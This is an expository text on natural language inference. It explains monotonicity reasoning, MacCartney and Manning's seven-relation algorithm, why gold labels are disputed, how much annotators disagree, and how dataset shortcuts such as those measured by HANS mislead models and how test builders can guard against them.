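1. Anyone who read every publication also read every book, so R(B') ⊆ R(B).
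2. The premise means that no student who read every book failed, so S ∩ R(B) ∩ F = ∅.
3. S ∩ R(B') ∩ F is a subset of S ∩ R(B) ∩ F, so it is empty too, and the hypothesis is true.

Replacing "book" with the more specific "novel" in the premise "No student who read every book failed" gives a neutral pair. Suppose one student read all the novels but no other books, and failed. The premise can still be true, but "No student who read every novel failed" is false. If nobody failed, both sentences are true.

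The same method gives the direction of the other words in the sentence.

| Word | Where it is, from the inside out | Direction | A hypothesis that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| student | restrictor of "no" | downward | No first-year student who read every book failed. |
| read | body of "every", restrictor of "no" | downward | No student who carefully read every book failed. |
| book | restrictor of "every", restrictor of "no" | upward | No student who read every publication failed. |
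| failed | body of "no" | downward | No student who read every book failed badly. |

If "most" replaces "every", "book" is in a position that is neither upward nor downward, and no outer operator can restore a direction.

The tester has to settle scope before counting the reversals. Van Benthem gives the example "No mortal man can slay every dragon". On the usual reading, no man can slay them all. "Dragon" is in an upward position, so it follows that no mortal man can slay every animal. Less naturally, the sentence can mean that every dragon is one that no mortal man can slay. "Dragon" is then in a downward position, and the inference to "every animal" fails because there may be animals that men can slay.

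According to van Benthem, medieval logicians already studied both kinds of replacement in a wide range of sentences, but had trouble giving a general account of sentences with several quantifiers. In 1986 van Benthem proposed a procedure for marking the direction of every position in a sentence's grammatical tree, and Sánchez Valencia worked it out in detail in 1991. As Icard and Moss describe it, the procedure marks the whole sentence as upward and then works inward, reversing the mark at each downward position. The result, called the monotonicity calculus, belongs to natural logic, which draws inferences from ordinary sentences without translating them into formal notation. Later programs such as *MonaLog* (2019) build on van Benthem's work.

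Even a correct count can give the wrong label when a sentence contains a pronoun. Van Benthem starts from the premises that everyone with a child owns a garden and that every owner of a garden waters it. Carelessly replacing "every owner of a garden" with "everyone who has a child" in the second premise gives the conclusion that everyone who has a child waters it. The pronoun "it" referred to the garden in the premise, but in the conclusion it refers to the child.

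### Seven relations between sentences

The monotonicity calculus can show that one term includes another, but it cannot represent terms that exclude each other. It therefore cannot infer "Stimpy is not a poodle" from "Stimpy is a cat", because that inference depends on the fact that no cat is a dog. MacCartney and Manning used five relations in 2007, one of which covered every kind of exclusion, and seven in their 2009 version.

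The seven relations come from comparing two sets, X and Y, within a set U of everything under consideration. U has four regions: things in both sets, only in X, only in Y, and in neither. Each region may be empty or not, which gives 16 combinations. MacCartney (2009), in *Natural Language Inference*, sets aside the nine in which X or Y is empty or contains everything, because ordinary expressions rarely have such meanings, and keeps the other seven.

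| Relation of X to Y | Definition | Example | Label if X is the premise and Y the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| equivalence | X = Y | couch, sofa | entailment |
| forward entailment | X ⊂ Y | crow, bird | entailment |
| reverse entailment | X ⊃ Y | European, French | neutral |
| negation | X ∩ Y = ∅ and X ∪ Y = U | human, nonhuman | contradiction |
| alternation | X ∩ Y = ∅ and X ∪ Y ≠ U | cat, dog | contradiction |
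| cover | X ∩ Y ≠ ∅ and X ∪ Y = U | animal, nonhuman | neutral |
| independence | none of the above | hungry, hippo | neutral |

For nouns, X and Y are sets of things. For whole sentences, they are the sets of situations in which the sentences are true. "Negation" in this table means the relation in which exactly one of the two sentences is true in any situation. In alternation, both can be false but not both true. In cover, both can be true but not both false.

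Confusing sets of things with sets of situations can lead to wrong labels. In *Synthetic Dataset for Evaluating Complex Compositional Knowledge for Natural Language Inference*, Akoju, Vacareanu and colleagues (2023) used the seven relations to label pairs by hand. They assigned negation to "Every turtle is following the fish" and "Every fish is following the turtle" because the set of turtles and the set of fish do not overlap. But both sentences can be true if a turtle and a fish are swimming in a circle, each following the other. The annotators also left 260 pairs undecided between negation and alternation, which does not affect the usual three labels because both relations count as contradictions.

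The differences among neutral pairs matter more, as two of the pairs about Ann show. "Ann is moving" and "Ann is dancing" are in reverse entailment. "Ann is moving" and "Ann is not dancing" are in cover, because at least one of them is always true. Both pairs are neutral, but negating both sentences in each pair gives different labels. The first pair becomes an entailment, since "Ann is not moving" entails "Ann is not dancing". The second becomes a contradiction between "Ann is not moving" and "Ann is dancing". Someone who knew only that the original pairs were neutral could not predict these labels.

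### The algorithm

MacCartney and Manning use the seven relations to break an inference into small steps:

1. Find a chain of edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis. Each edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word or phrase.
2. For each edit, find the relation between the old and new wording, ignoring the rest of the sentence. Replacing "cat" with "dog" gives alternation. Deleting an ordinary modifier, as in "red car" to "car", gives forward entailment, and inserting one gives reverse entailment. Inserting or deleting "not" gives negation.
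3. Project that relation through the surrounding words to find the relation between the whole sentence before the edit and the whole sentence after it.
4. Join the relations from all the edits to find how the premise is related to the hypothesis.
5. Convert the result to one of the three labels.

Projection extends the idea of upward and downward positions to exclusion. The table shows the main cases. Equivalence and independence always stay the same.

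| Relation between the two terms | After "not" | In the body of "some" | In the body of "all" | In the body of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forward entailment | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment | reverse entailment |
| reverse entailment | forward entailment | reverse entailment | reverse entailment | forward entailment |
| negation | negation | cover | alternation | alternation |
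| alternation | cover | independence | alternation | independence |
| cover | alternation | cover | independence | alternation |

"Bark" and "do not bark" are related by negation. In the body of "some", this relation becomes cover, because at least one of "Some dogs bark" and "Some dogs do not bark" must be true, and both can be. In the body of "all", it becomes alternation, because "All dogs bark" and "All dogs are silent" cannot both be true, but both are false if only some dogs bark. These results assume that the restrictor is not empty. If there were no dogs, both sentences with "some" would be false and, under the set definition, both sentences with "all" would be true.

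Joining means working out the relation between X and Z from the relation between X and Y and the relation between Y and Z. Two forward entailments give another forward entailment, and two negations give an equivalence. Alternation followed by negation gives forward entailment. For instance, "fish" and "human" exclude each other, and "nonhuman" covers everything that is not human, so all fish are nonhuman. Negation followed by alternation gives reverse entailment instead.

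The route from "Stimpy is a cat" to "Stimpy is not a poodle" takes three edits.

| Edit | Resulting sentence | Relation between the words | Relation after projection | Relation of the premise to the resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "cat" with "dog" | Stimpy is a dog. | alternation | alternation | alternation |
| Insert "not" | Stimpy is not a dog. | negation | negation | forward entailment |
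| Replace "dog" with "poodle" | Stimpy is not a poodle. | reverse entailment | forward entailment | forward entailment |

Replacing "cat" with "dog" in "Stimpy is a cat" gives alternation, because nothing is both a cat and a dog, and the sentence has no operator that would change this relation. Inserting "not" then gives negation. Joining alternation with negation produces forward entailment. If Stimpy is a cat, Stimpy is not a dog, but something that is not a dog need not be a cat.

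The last step replaces "dog" with "poodle". "Dog" is the more general word, so the relation between the two words is reverse entailment. The replacement comes after "not", which turns reverse entailment into forward entailment, so "Stimpy is not a dog" entails "Stimpy is not a poodle". Joining this with the forward entailment from the previous step gives forward entailment again, so the label is entailment.

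### Where the algorithm fails

Joining two relations often loses information. If X excludes Y and Y excludes Z, X and Z could be related in several ways. In MacCartney's examples, gasoline is not water and water is not petrol, but gasoline and petrol are the same thing. A pistol is not a knife and a knife is not a gun, but a pistol is a gun. A rose is not an orchid and an orchid is not a daisy, and a rose is not a daisy either. Of the 49 ways to join two of the seven relations, 17 leave more than one possibility open. If the relations are chosen at random, it takes an average of only five joins to lose all information about how the first expression is related to the last.

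This can produce a wrong label even for short sentences. "Not all birds fly" and "Some birds do not fly" both mean that at least one bird does not fly, so the correct relation is equivalence. The algorithm needs three edits:

1. Deleting "not" gives "All birds fly", which is in negation with the premise.
2. Replacing "all" with "some" gives "Some birds fly". This is a forward entailment if there are birds. Negation joined with forward entailment makes cover.
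3. Inserting "not" in the body of "some" gives "Some birds do not fly". The projected relation is cover, and cover joined with cover leaves five of the seven relations possible.

Those five include equivalence, so the result is correct but not very informative. All six orders of the edits end the same way. NatLog, the program that implements the algorithm, treats every undecided result as independence, so it labels the pair neutral when the correct label is entailment. Comparing the conditions on k and m gives the correct label, because both sentences require m ≥ 1.

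The order of the edits usually makes no difference. "The doctor didn't hesitate to recommend Prozac" entails "The doctor recommended medication", and MacCartney finds that all six orders of the three edits give this result. But a badly chosen chain of edits can miss an answer that another chain finds. MacCartney considers the premise "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" and the hypothesis "James Dean didn't dance without pants". The algorithm finds the entailment if it deletes "refused to" before inserting the negation, or if it inserts the negation first but outside "refuse", as in "didn't refuse to move". It fails if it first inserts "not" inside the scope of "refused", as in "refused not to move". That edit gives alternation, and so does deleting "refused to" afterwards. Joining the two leaves several relations open, and the later edits cannot narrow them down.

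MacCartney has no proof that different orders can never give incompatible answers. The answers would conflict if a language had an adverb that added nothing to the meaning of a sentence but reversed the direction of the verb. MacCartney knows of no such word, and it is hard to imagine what one would mean.

The algorithm's output also depends on the relations supplied in step 2, which are sometimes debatable. MacCartney and Manning derive a contradiction between "We were not permitted to smoke" and "We smoked Cuban cigars" by treating the first sentence as entailing "We did not smoke". Under a strict standard this entailment fails, because people sometimes smoke where they are not allowed to. If the relation between being permitted to smoke and smoking is independence instead, the final label is neutral.

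Finally, the algorithm has no general way to combine several premises. It starts from one sentence and edits it into another, so it cannot use "If it rains, the match is off" together with "It is raining" to conclude that the match is off. If the extra premise can be expressed as a relation between two terms, the tester can enter it in that form. For example, entering "All men are mortal" as a forward entailment from "man" to "mortal" lets the algorithm get from "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal". When MacCartney and Manning tested their 2007 program on FraCaS, they left out 151 problems with more than one premise, about 45% of the set.

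## Pairs on which the correct label is disputed

There is a case for each of the three labels even for a pair as simple as the premise "All dogs bark" and the hypothesis "Some dogs bark". The label is entailment if the tester assumes that there are dogs, neutral if the tester does not, and contradiction if "some dogs" means "some dogs but not all". The rules for quantifiers and negation cannot determine which label is correct, because they apply only once it is clear what each sentence means.

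### Whether "all" requires that something exists

Existential import is the assumption that people say "all S are P" and "no S are P" only where some S exists. Traditional logic usually makes this assumption, and modern predicate logic does not. With the assumption, "All unicorns are mammals" entails "Some unicorns are mammals". In modern logic the pair is neutral, because if there are no unicorns, the first sentence is true and the second is false. The example comes from *A Syllogistic Probe* (2026), a benchmark on which a model's score depends on which logic supplies the gold labels.

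The square of opposition is a diagram of the traditional relations among four kinds of sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) lists six. Two hold in both traditional and modern logic: "All S are P" contradicts "Some S are not P", and "No S are P" contradicts "Some S are P". The other four fail in modern logic if there are no S.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Traditional relation | Label with existential import | Label without it |
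|---|---|---|---|---|
| All S are P. | Some S are P. | the premise entails the hypothesis | entailment | neutral |
| No S are P. | Some S are not P. | the premise entails the hypothesis | entailment | neutral |
| All S are P. | No S are P. | they cannot both be true | contradiction | neutral |
| Some S are P. | Some S are not P. | they cannot both be false | neutral | neutral |

All four relations depend on existential import, the condition that k + m ≥ 1, where k is again the number of S that are P and m is the number that are not. "All" requires m = 0, which forces k ≥ 1, the condition for "some". "No" requires k = 0, which forces m ≥ 1. If "all" and "no" were both true, or both sentences with "some" were false, k and m would both be zero. "Most S are P" entails "Some S are P" in either logic, because k > m implies k ≥ 1.

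The usual argument against the traditional square uses a class with no members. If there are no S, "Some S are P" is false, so "No S are P" is true. The square then implies "Some S are not P", which is false because there are no S. The encyclopedia's reply is that Aristotle worded this last sentence as "Not every S is P". If "Every S is P" requires an S, then "Not every S is P" is true when there are none. On this reading, affirmative sentences need an S to be true and negative ones do not. A tester who adopts it has to watch the wording, because "No unicorns have horns" entails "Not all unicorns have horns" but not "Some unicorns do not have horns", at least in the ordinary English sense.

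According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most English speakers give "Every S is P" existential import, meaning they take it to require that there are some S. But there are clear exceptions. Pima Open's *Module 3*, part of an online logic textbook, cites a universal claim about deserters whose purpose is to ensure that there are none. Scientists also generalise about things that may not exist. Whether to assume existential import matters most in tests that use unicorns or invented nouns. Nobody doubts that there are dogs, so a reader who uses background knowledge will probably label the pair about dogs as entailment without thinking about empty classes.

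### Whether "some" means "not all"

Someone who says "Jo ate some of the cake" suggests that Jo did not eat all of it. Linguists call this kind of suggestion a scalar implicature. The listener reasons that a cooperative speaker who knew that Jo had eaten the whole cake would have said so, because "all" is more informative than "some". But the speaker can add "In fact, Jo ate all of it" without contradicting themselves, so "not all" is not part of the literal meaning of "some".

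"Some dogs bark" is neutral toward "Not all dogs bark" if the task is about literal meaning. But in many NLI datasets the label depends on what a typical reader would infer, and typical readers often infer "not all", which supports labeling the pair as entailment.

Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, tested whether NLI models follow the logical or the pragmatic reading of a sentence. Their dataset, IMPPRES, has more than 25,000 pairs automatically generated from templates. Each pair that tests implicature has a logical label, based on literal meaning, and a pragmatic label, which takes the implicature into account.

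| Premise contains | Hypothesis contains | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| some | not all | neutral | entailment |
| not all | some | neutral | entailment |
| some | all | neutral | contradiction |
| all | some | entailment | contradiction |
| not all | none | neutral | contradiction |
| none | not all | entailment | contradiction |

The two logical labels of entailment are correct only with existential import. The researchers added control pairs, such as "all" with "not all", that are contradictions on both readings. They then tested three models trained on MultiNLI, and only BERT passed the controls. On the six kinds of pair in the table, BERT gave the pragmatic label 55% of the time, the logical label 36% and neither 9%. The logical and pragmatic labels differ in every row, so the same answers would score 36% against the logical labels and 55% against the pragmatic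 ones.

BERT did not follow either reading consistently. It gave more pragmatic answers when "some" was in the premise and "all" in the hypothesis than the other way round, and fewer when the sentences contained negation. It probably did not learn the implicature from MultiNLI. Three experts examined 200 MultiNLI pairs, and at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs, none of which involved "some" and "all". Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned it from ordinary text during its earlier training. They could not test other scales equally well because BERT treated words such as "good" and "excellent" as synonyms.

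### Whether both sentences describe the same event

SNLI pairs the premise "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" with the hypothesis "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that the label would probably be neutral if the sentences could describe different roads. Entailment can also depend on what the sentences refer to. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York.

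Assuming a shared scene can also conflict with the set definition of a quantifier. Bowman and colleagues note that a worker who reads "A dog is lying in the grass" can safely assume that the photo shows only one dog, and write a contradiction about that dog. But "a dog" normally means "at least one dog", and there may be two, so "A dog is lying in the grass" is strictly neutral toward "A dog is standing up". A model that has learned SNLI's convention may predict "contradiction" and be marked wrong on a test with strict labels.

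Williams and colleagues expected this issue to cause disagreement in MultiNLI, where most premises do not describe photos. They refined the instructions by trial and error, and their annotators then agreed almost as often as SNLI's. People can evidently share a convention without formal rules, but a model that learns the convention may apply it where it does not hold.

Chen and colleagues tested this with RefNLI, a set of 1,143 pairs. Each pair combines a claim with a sentence from Wikipedia, usually about something else. To make the set difficult, the researchers chose only pairs that an existing NLI model had labelled entailment or contradiction. They added a fourth label, "ambiguous", for pairs whose label depends on an unclear reference. For example, the claim that Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001 is paired with a sentence in which "he" made his directorial debut in 2009.

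The set has 905 neutral pairs, 135 ambiguous ones, 66 contradictions and 37 entailments. A model fine-tuned only on SNLI recognised 22% of the neutral pairs, and the same model trained on five datasets recognised 54%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a large language model given eight solved examples, recognised 90%, but nearly two-thirds of its "contradiction" answers were wrong.

### What follows from "birds fly"

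"Birds fly" is a generic, a generalization that has no explicit quantifier and allows exceptions. If Tweety is a bird, a reader can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies unless evidence suggests that Tweety is unusual. The label is therefore entailment under the typical-reader standard, but neutral under the strict standard because Tweety could be a penguin.

Replacing the generic with a quantifier does not settle the dispute, because generics have no fixed condition on k and m. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) note that "Canadians are right-handed" is false even though most Canadians are, while "Pit bulls attack children" can be true because a small number of pit bulls do.

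Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 language models on 20 patterns of default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds unless further information overrides it. For eight of the patterns, they also asked whether the conclusion followed deductively and repeated that question with "all" in the premise. The table shows the average results for the Tweety pattern, with 20 examples of each question.

| Premises | Question | Correct answer | Average accuracy |
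|---|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Can we defeasibly infer that Tweety flies? | yes | 80.5% |
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Does it deductively follow that Tweety flies? | no | 25.1% |
| All birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Does it deductively follow that Tweety flies? | yes | 74.8% |

The models accepted the deductive inference about 75% of the time, whether or not the premise contained "all". They may have read the generic as a universal statement, or ignored the difference between "defeasibly" and "deductively". Some may simply have tended to answer "yes". Models that did better on the default question generally did worse at rejecting the deductive inference (correlation −0.68).

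Results for the other patterns were similar. Average accuracy was 59–87% on the default questions, but only 25–61% on the strict ones for seven of the eight patterns. In the eighth, one premise is that Tweety does not fly, and the models correctly rejected the conclusion 90% of the time. Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy on the default questions. Among models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11 percentage points, and some of the errors came from applying strict deductive logic. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these results are weak evidence about models of late 2026.

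### How much people disagree

Only 58% of the SNLI pairs labelled by five people received the same label from all five. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) examined whether carelessness could explain all such disagreement. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

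If each pair had one correct answer and people made random errors, the ratings should cluster around a single point. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested how well this single-cluster model predicted ten held-out ratings, compared with a model that allowed several clusters. Most pairs had one cluster, but 20% had a substantial second one. In one such pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful.

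Extra context did not reduce disagreement. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 when they compared sentences, and 0.56 when the premise was a paragraph. Part of the increase could come from fatigue from reading longer texts. Evidence that the ratings formed separate clusters also increased between words and sentences, which random errors would not explain, but it hardly changed between sentences and paragraphs.

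Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, collected 100 labels per pair for ChaosNLI, a dataset that includes 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI, all chosen because only three of the original five labels agreed. The new majority label differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The changed pairs make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and 5% of the full MultiNLI development set.

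One premise describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. In another pair, a person glides with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". The new annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral.

Nie and colleagues also compared the annotators' answers with the probabilities that nine fine-tuned models gave to the three labels. Let p be the distribution of human labels, q the model's probabilities and r the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon distance is √(½KL(p‖r) + ½KL(q‖r)), where KL(p‖r) is the sum of p log(p/r) over the labels. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and at most 1. Two separate groups of 100 people were about 0.06 apart on the SNLI pairs and 0.07 on the MultiNLI pairs.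 The closest model on each dataset was 0.22 from the human answers for SNLI and 0.31 for MultiNLI. Giving each label a probability of one third did slightly better on MultiNLI, at 0.30. The models' accuracy was about 90% on the pairs people agreed on most and about 50% on those they agreed on least.

*Lost in Inference* repeated the comparison with six large language models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, dating from 2023 and 2024. Their distributions were closer to the human ones than the older models' were, and larger models came closer than smaller ones. They were still much further from the human answers than two groups of people were from each other.

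The study also tested whether five older NLI datasets can still separate strong models from weak ones. Four clearly separated larger models from smaller ones when the prompt included solved examples. On the fifth, where models choose the more plausible of two explanations, Llama's 70-billion-parameter version did as well as the 405-billion-parameter version.

Higher scores did not always reflect better reasoning. The researchers examined 40 MultiNLI pairs that the largest Llama model got wrong and found some room for interpretation in all of them. In one pair, the premise includes "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, which 69 of 100 people chose, while the other 31 chose neutral, as the model did. Stronger models probably make fewer clear mistakes, so disputed pairs may account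 for a larger share of their errors.

### What a test builder can do

One option is to state a convention. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of syllogisms, assumes throughout that every term applies to at least one thing, so a program can compute each label exactly. Testers also need to give the convention to the model, not just state it in a paper. *Some Reflections on the Set-based and the Conditional-based Interpretations of Statements* (2014) proposes adding existential import as an explicit assumption where an inference needs it. A tester can do this by adding "There are dogs" to the premise. In other disputed pairs, "some, and possibly all" cancels the implicature "not all", "in the same photo" fixes the scene, and "all" or "most" can replace a generic. Changing the sentences also works for fine-tuned models, which usually cannot follow instructions about interpretation.

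Dropping disputed pairs is simpler. Bowman and colleagues excluded the 2% of pairs without a majority label from training and evaluation. But disagreement can also mean that a pair is difficult, so a strict filter may remove the pairs most useful for testing reasoning.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, like Nie and colleagues, instead recommend keeping the distribution of annotators' answers and scoring models on how closely they match it. This needs many annotators per pair, and it suits tests of everyday interpretation better than tests of logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to "entailment by democracy" because people make systematic reasoning errors, and a model that copied those errors could still score well. For example, if 40% of annotators wrongly thought that "All violinists are vegetarians" entails "All vegetarians are violinists", a model would have to give the wrong label a probability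 of 40% to match them.

For quantifiers, a tester can avoid disputes over the correct label by giving each legitimate reading its own gold label, as Jeretič and colleagues did. If the premise is "Some dogs bark" and the hypothesis is "Not all dogs bark", "neutral" is correct on the logical reading and "entailment" is correct on the pragmatic one, while "contradiction" is wrong on both.

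## Building and scoring a test that shortcuts cannot pass

A shortcut is a rule that produces correct labels on a dataset without the reasoning the dataset was meant to test. For example, a model that answers "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" will often be right on SNLI, because crowdworkers often wrote contradictions by adding a negation. Shortcuts can work even when the gold labels are correct, so the tester has to include pairs on which the likely shortcuts fail and score the answers so that those failures show.

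### Clues in the hypothesis

The label of an NLI pair depends on how two sentences are related, so the hypothesis alone should not reveal it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Using only single words and short word sequences, it labelled 67% of the SNLI test pairs and about 53% of the MultiNLI test pairs correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

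The clues, known as annotation artefacts, come from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. To write something true, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". To write something that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose. To write something false, many used "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example of a true caption, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

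The classifier's success shows that the clues exist, but not that ordinary NLI models use them. Gururangan and colleagues therefore divided each test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three models trained on full pairs scored 93% on the easy SNLI pairs and 73% on the hard ones, and 88% and 64% on MultiNLI. The models did much better than guessing on the hard pairs, so they clearly used the premise too, but the clues probably explain part of the gap between easy and hard pairs.

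Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. SICK passed because the classifier did no better than that baseline. But earlier research, cited by Gururangan and colleagues, had found that negation and word overlap predict SICK's labels well. A dataset can therefore pass a hypothesis-only check and still contain shortcuts that use both sentences.

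Pairs written by language models have the same problem more severely. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. BERT, fine-tuned on the hypotheses alone, scored 86–96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. In the training set GPT-4 generated, which has about 134,000 pairs, "swimming" occurs some 16,000 times, 92% of them in contradictions. Checking the labels would not have revealed the problem, because the researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, compared with 93% for SNLI.

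### Word overlap as a cue for entailment

The pairs about delegates and their reports showed that shared words do not guarantee entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models learn to treat them as a guarantee anyway, because MultiNLI contains few counterexamples. They found 2,158 training pairs that support the rule "a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words", and only 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, such as "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle those with a negation shortcut and keep the overlap rule for everything else.

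Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs generated from templates and targets three versions of the rule. The rule gives the right answer for half of the pairs and fails for the other half, as in these examples.

| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The premise entails anything made from its words. | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
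| The premise entails any unbroken sequence of its words. | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| The premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences even when the subject and object are swapped, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They also used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in each construction they needed, which means unfamiliar verbs cannot explain the errors.

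Four models trained on MultiNLI were almost always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise. When it did not, they mostly scored below 10%, although random guessing between "entailment" and "non-entailment" would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The average over all of HANS hides this pattern. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with 84.6% accuracy on MultiNLI scores 52.4% on HANS, close to chance. Guessing would get about half of each group right, but this model got only 9.5% of the non-entailed word-overlap pairs right, a figure that varied widely between training runs. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that its baseline models, which saw only the text of each pair, answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs.

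Some large language models make the same errors. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on samples from HANS. Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 recognised all the non-entailed pairs whose hypothesis only reuses words from the premise, but only 74% of those whose hypothesis copies an unbroken sequence of words and 80% of those whose hypothesis copies a complete clause. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 42%, 6% and 1% on the same three types.

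### Negation and remembered facts

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether negation words alone can mislead a language model. They took 3,000 MultiNLI pairs and added a phrase such as "and green is not red" to each hypothesis. The phrase is always true, so the label should stay the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%.

Negation is probably not the whole explanation. Accuracy also fell, to 67.4%, when the researchers inserted phrases without negation, such as "and red is red", five times in a row. Two of their six negative phrases, "nothing comes from nothing" and "history never change", are also not logical truths. A strict reader could say that a premise no longer entails a hypothesis that includes one of them. Entailments made up a third of the pairs and these two phrases a third of the additions, so about one label in nine is disputable. A safer test would add a negative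 phrase and, separately, an equally long positive one to the same hypotheses and compare the results.

A language model may also use memory as a shortcut, labeling a hypothesis as entailed because it resembles something in its training text, regardless of the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts this with hypothesis-only clues, which come from how people built a particular dataset. Rewriting the dataset to remove these clues does not remove what the model has already learned in training.

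McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, measured the effect in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they gave it the hypothesis with a randomly chosen premise about the same people or things. For instance, the premise "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The models were about twice as likely to answer "entailment" if they had called the hypothesis true. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so a few of these answers were correct.

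The researchers also changed the names in pairs that were real entailments, which left the inference the same. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of them with the original names, 76% with placeholders such as "location X", and 55% with other well-known names. In a third experiment, models more readily accepted a hypothesis whose wording was more common than the premise's. This often gives the right answer, because general words such as "run" tend to be more common than specific ones such as "sprint". These models are from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the effects may be different today, but the same controls work for newer models.

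### Choosing the pairs

A tester can derive the labels from the rules for quantifiers and negation. It is harder to choose sentence pairs for which those rules and the shortcuts give different labels.

Minimal pairs are a good start. A minimal pair is two items that differ in one word, where that word changes the label. In the earlier pairs about dogs and puppies, for example, one item has "all" and the other has "some". A model that ignores the quantifier gets at least one of them wrong.

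Each hypothesis should also appear under several labels. The eight pairs about Ann dancing and moving do this only partly. "Ann is moving" is entailed by "Ann is dancing" and neutral after "Ann is not dancing", but no premise contradicts it. Two new premises fill the gaps:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is waltzing. | Ann is dancing. | entailment |
| Ann is waltzing. | Ann is not dancing. | contradiction |
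| Ann is standing still. | Ann is moving. | contradiction |
| Ann is standing still. | Ann is not moving. | entailment |

With these additions, each of the four hypotheses appears once under each label. Any rule that uses only the hypothesis now gets exactly 4 of the 12 pairs right, the same as guessing. Gururangan and colleagues likewise recommend balancing clues across labels instead of deleting the pairs that contain them. If a tester deletes every contradiction with the word "no", "no" becomes evidence for the other two labels.

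The premises still contain a clue. "Ann is moving" and "Ann is not dancing" are neutral toward every hypothesis in the set, so a rule that uses only the premise can get 8 of the 12 right. The tester could pair "Ann is moving" with "Ann is standing still", a contradiction, and with "Ann is not standing still", an entailment. The tester would then need to balance the new hypotheses too.

With invented nouns, a model can't rely on remembered facts and has to infer "All small blickets are green" from the premise "All blickets are green". But invented nouns have no known relations to each other, so the pair has to supply them, either with an adjective such as "small" or with an extra premise such as "All wugs are blickets". If the label depends on whether any blickets exist, the tester has to specify that too. False premises about real things avoid both problems. "All dogs are reptiles" entails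 "All puppies are reptiles", but a model that relies on memory would reject the conclusion.

A tester can check a fine-tuned model for systematicity by holding out combinations. For example, the training pairs might change the restrictor of "no" and the body of "at most three", while the test pairs change the body of "no". The model has then seen every word and both kinds of change, but not this combination. Without such separation, a high score may only mean that the test resembles the training data. *MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a transformer trained and tested on MultiNLI scored 90%, but the same kind of model trained on SICK scored 53% on MultiNLI. Part of the gap may come from different labelling conventions, such as whether both sentences are assumed to describe the same event.

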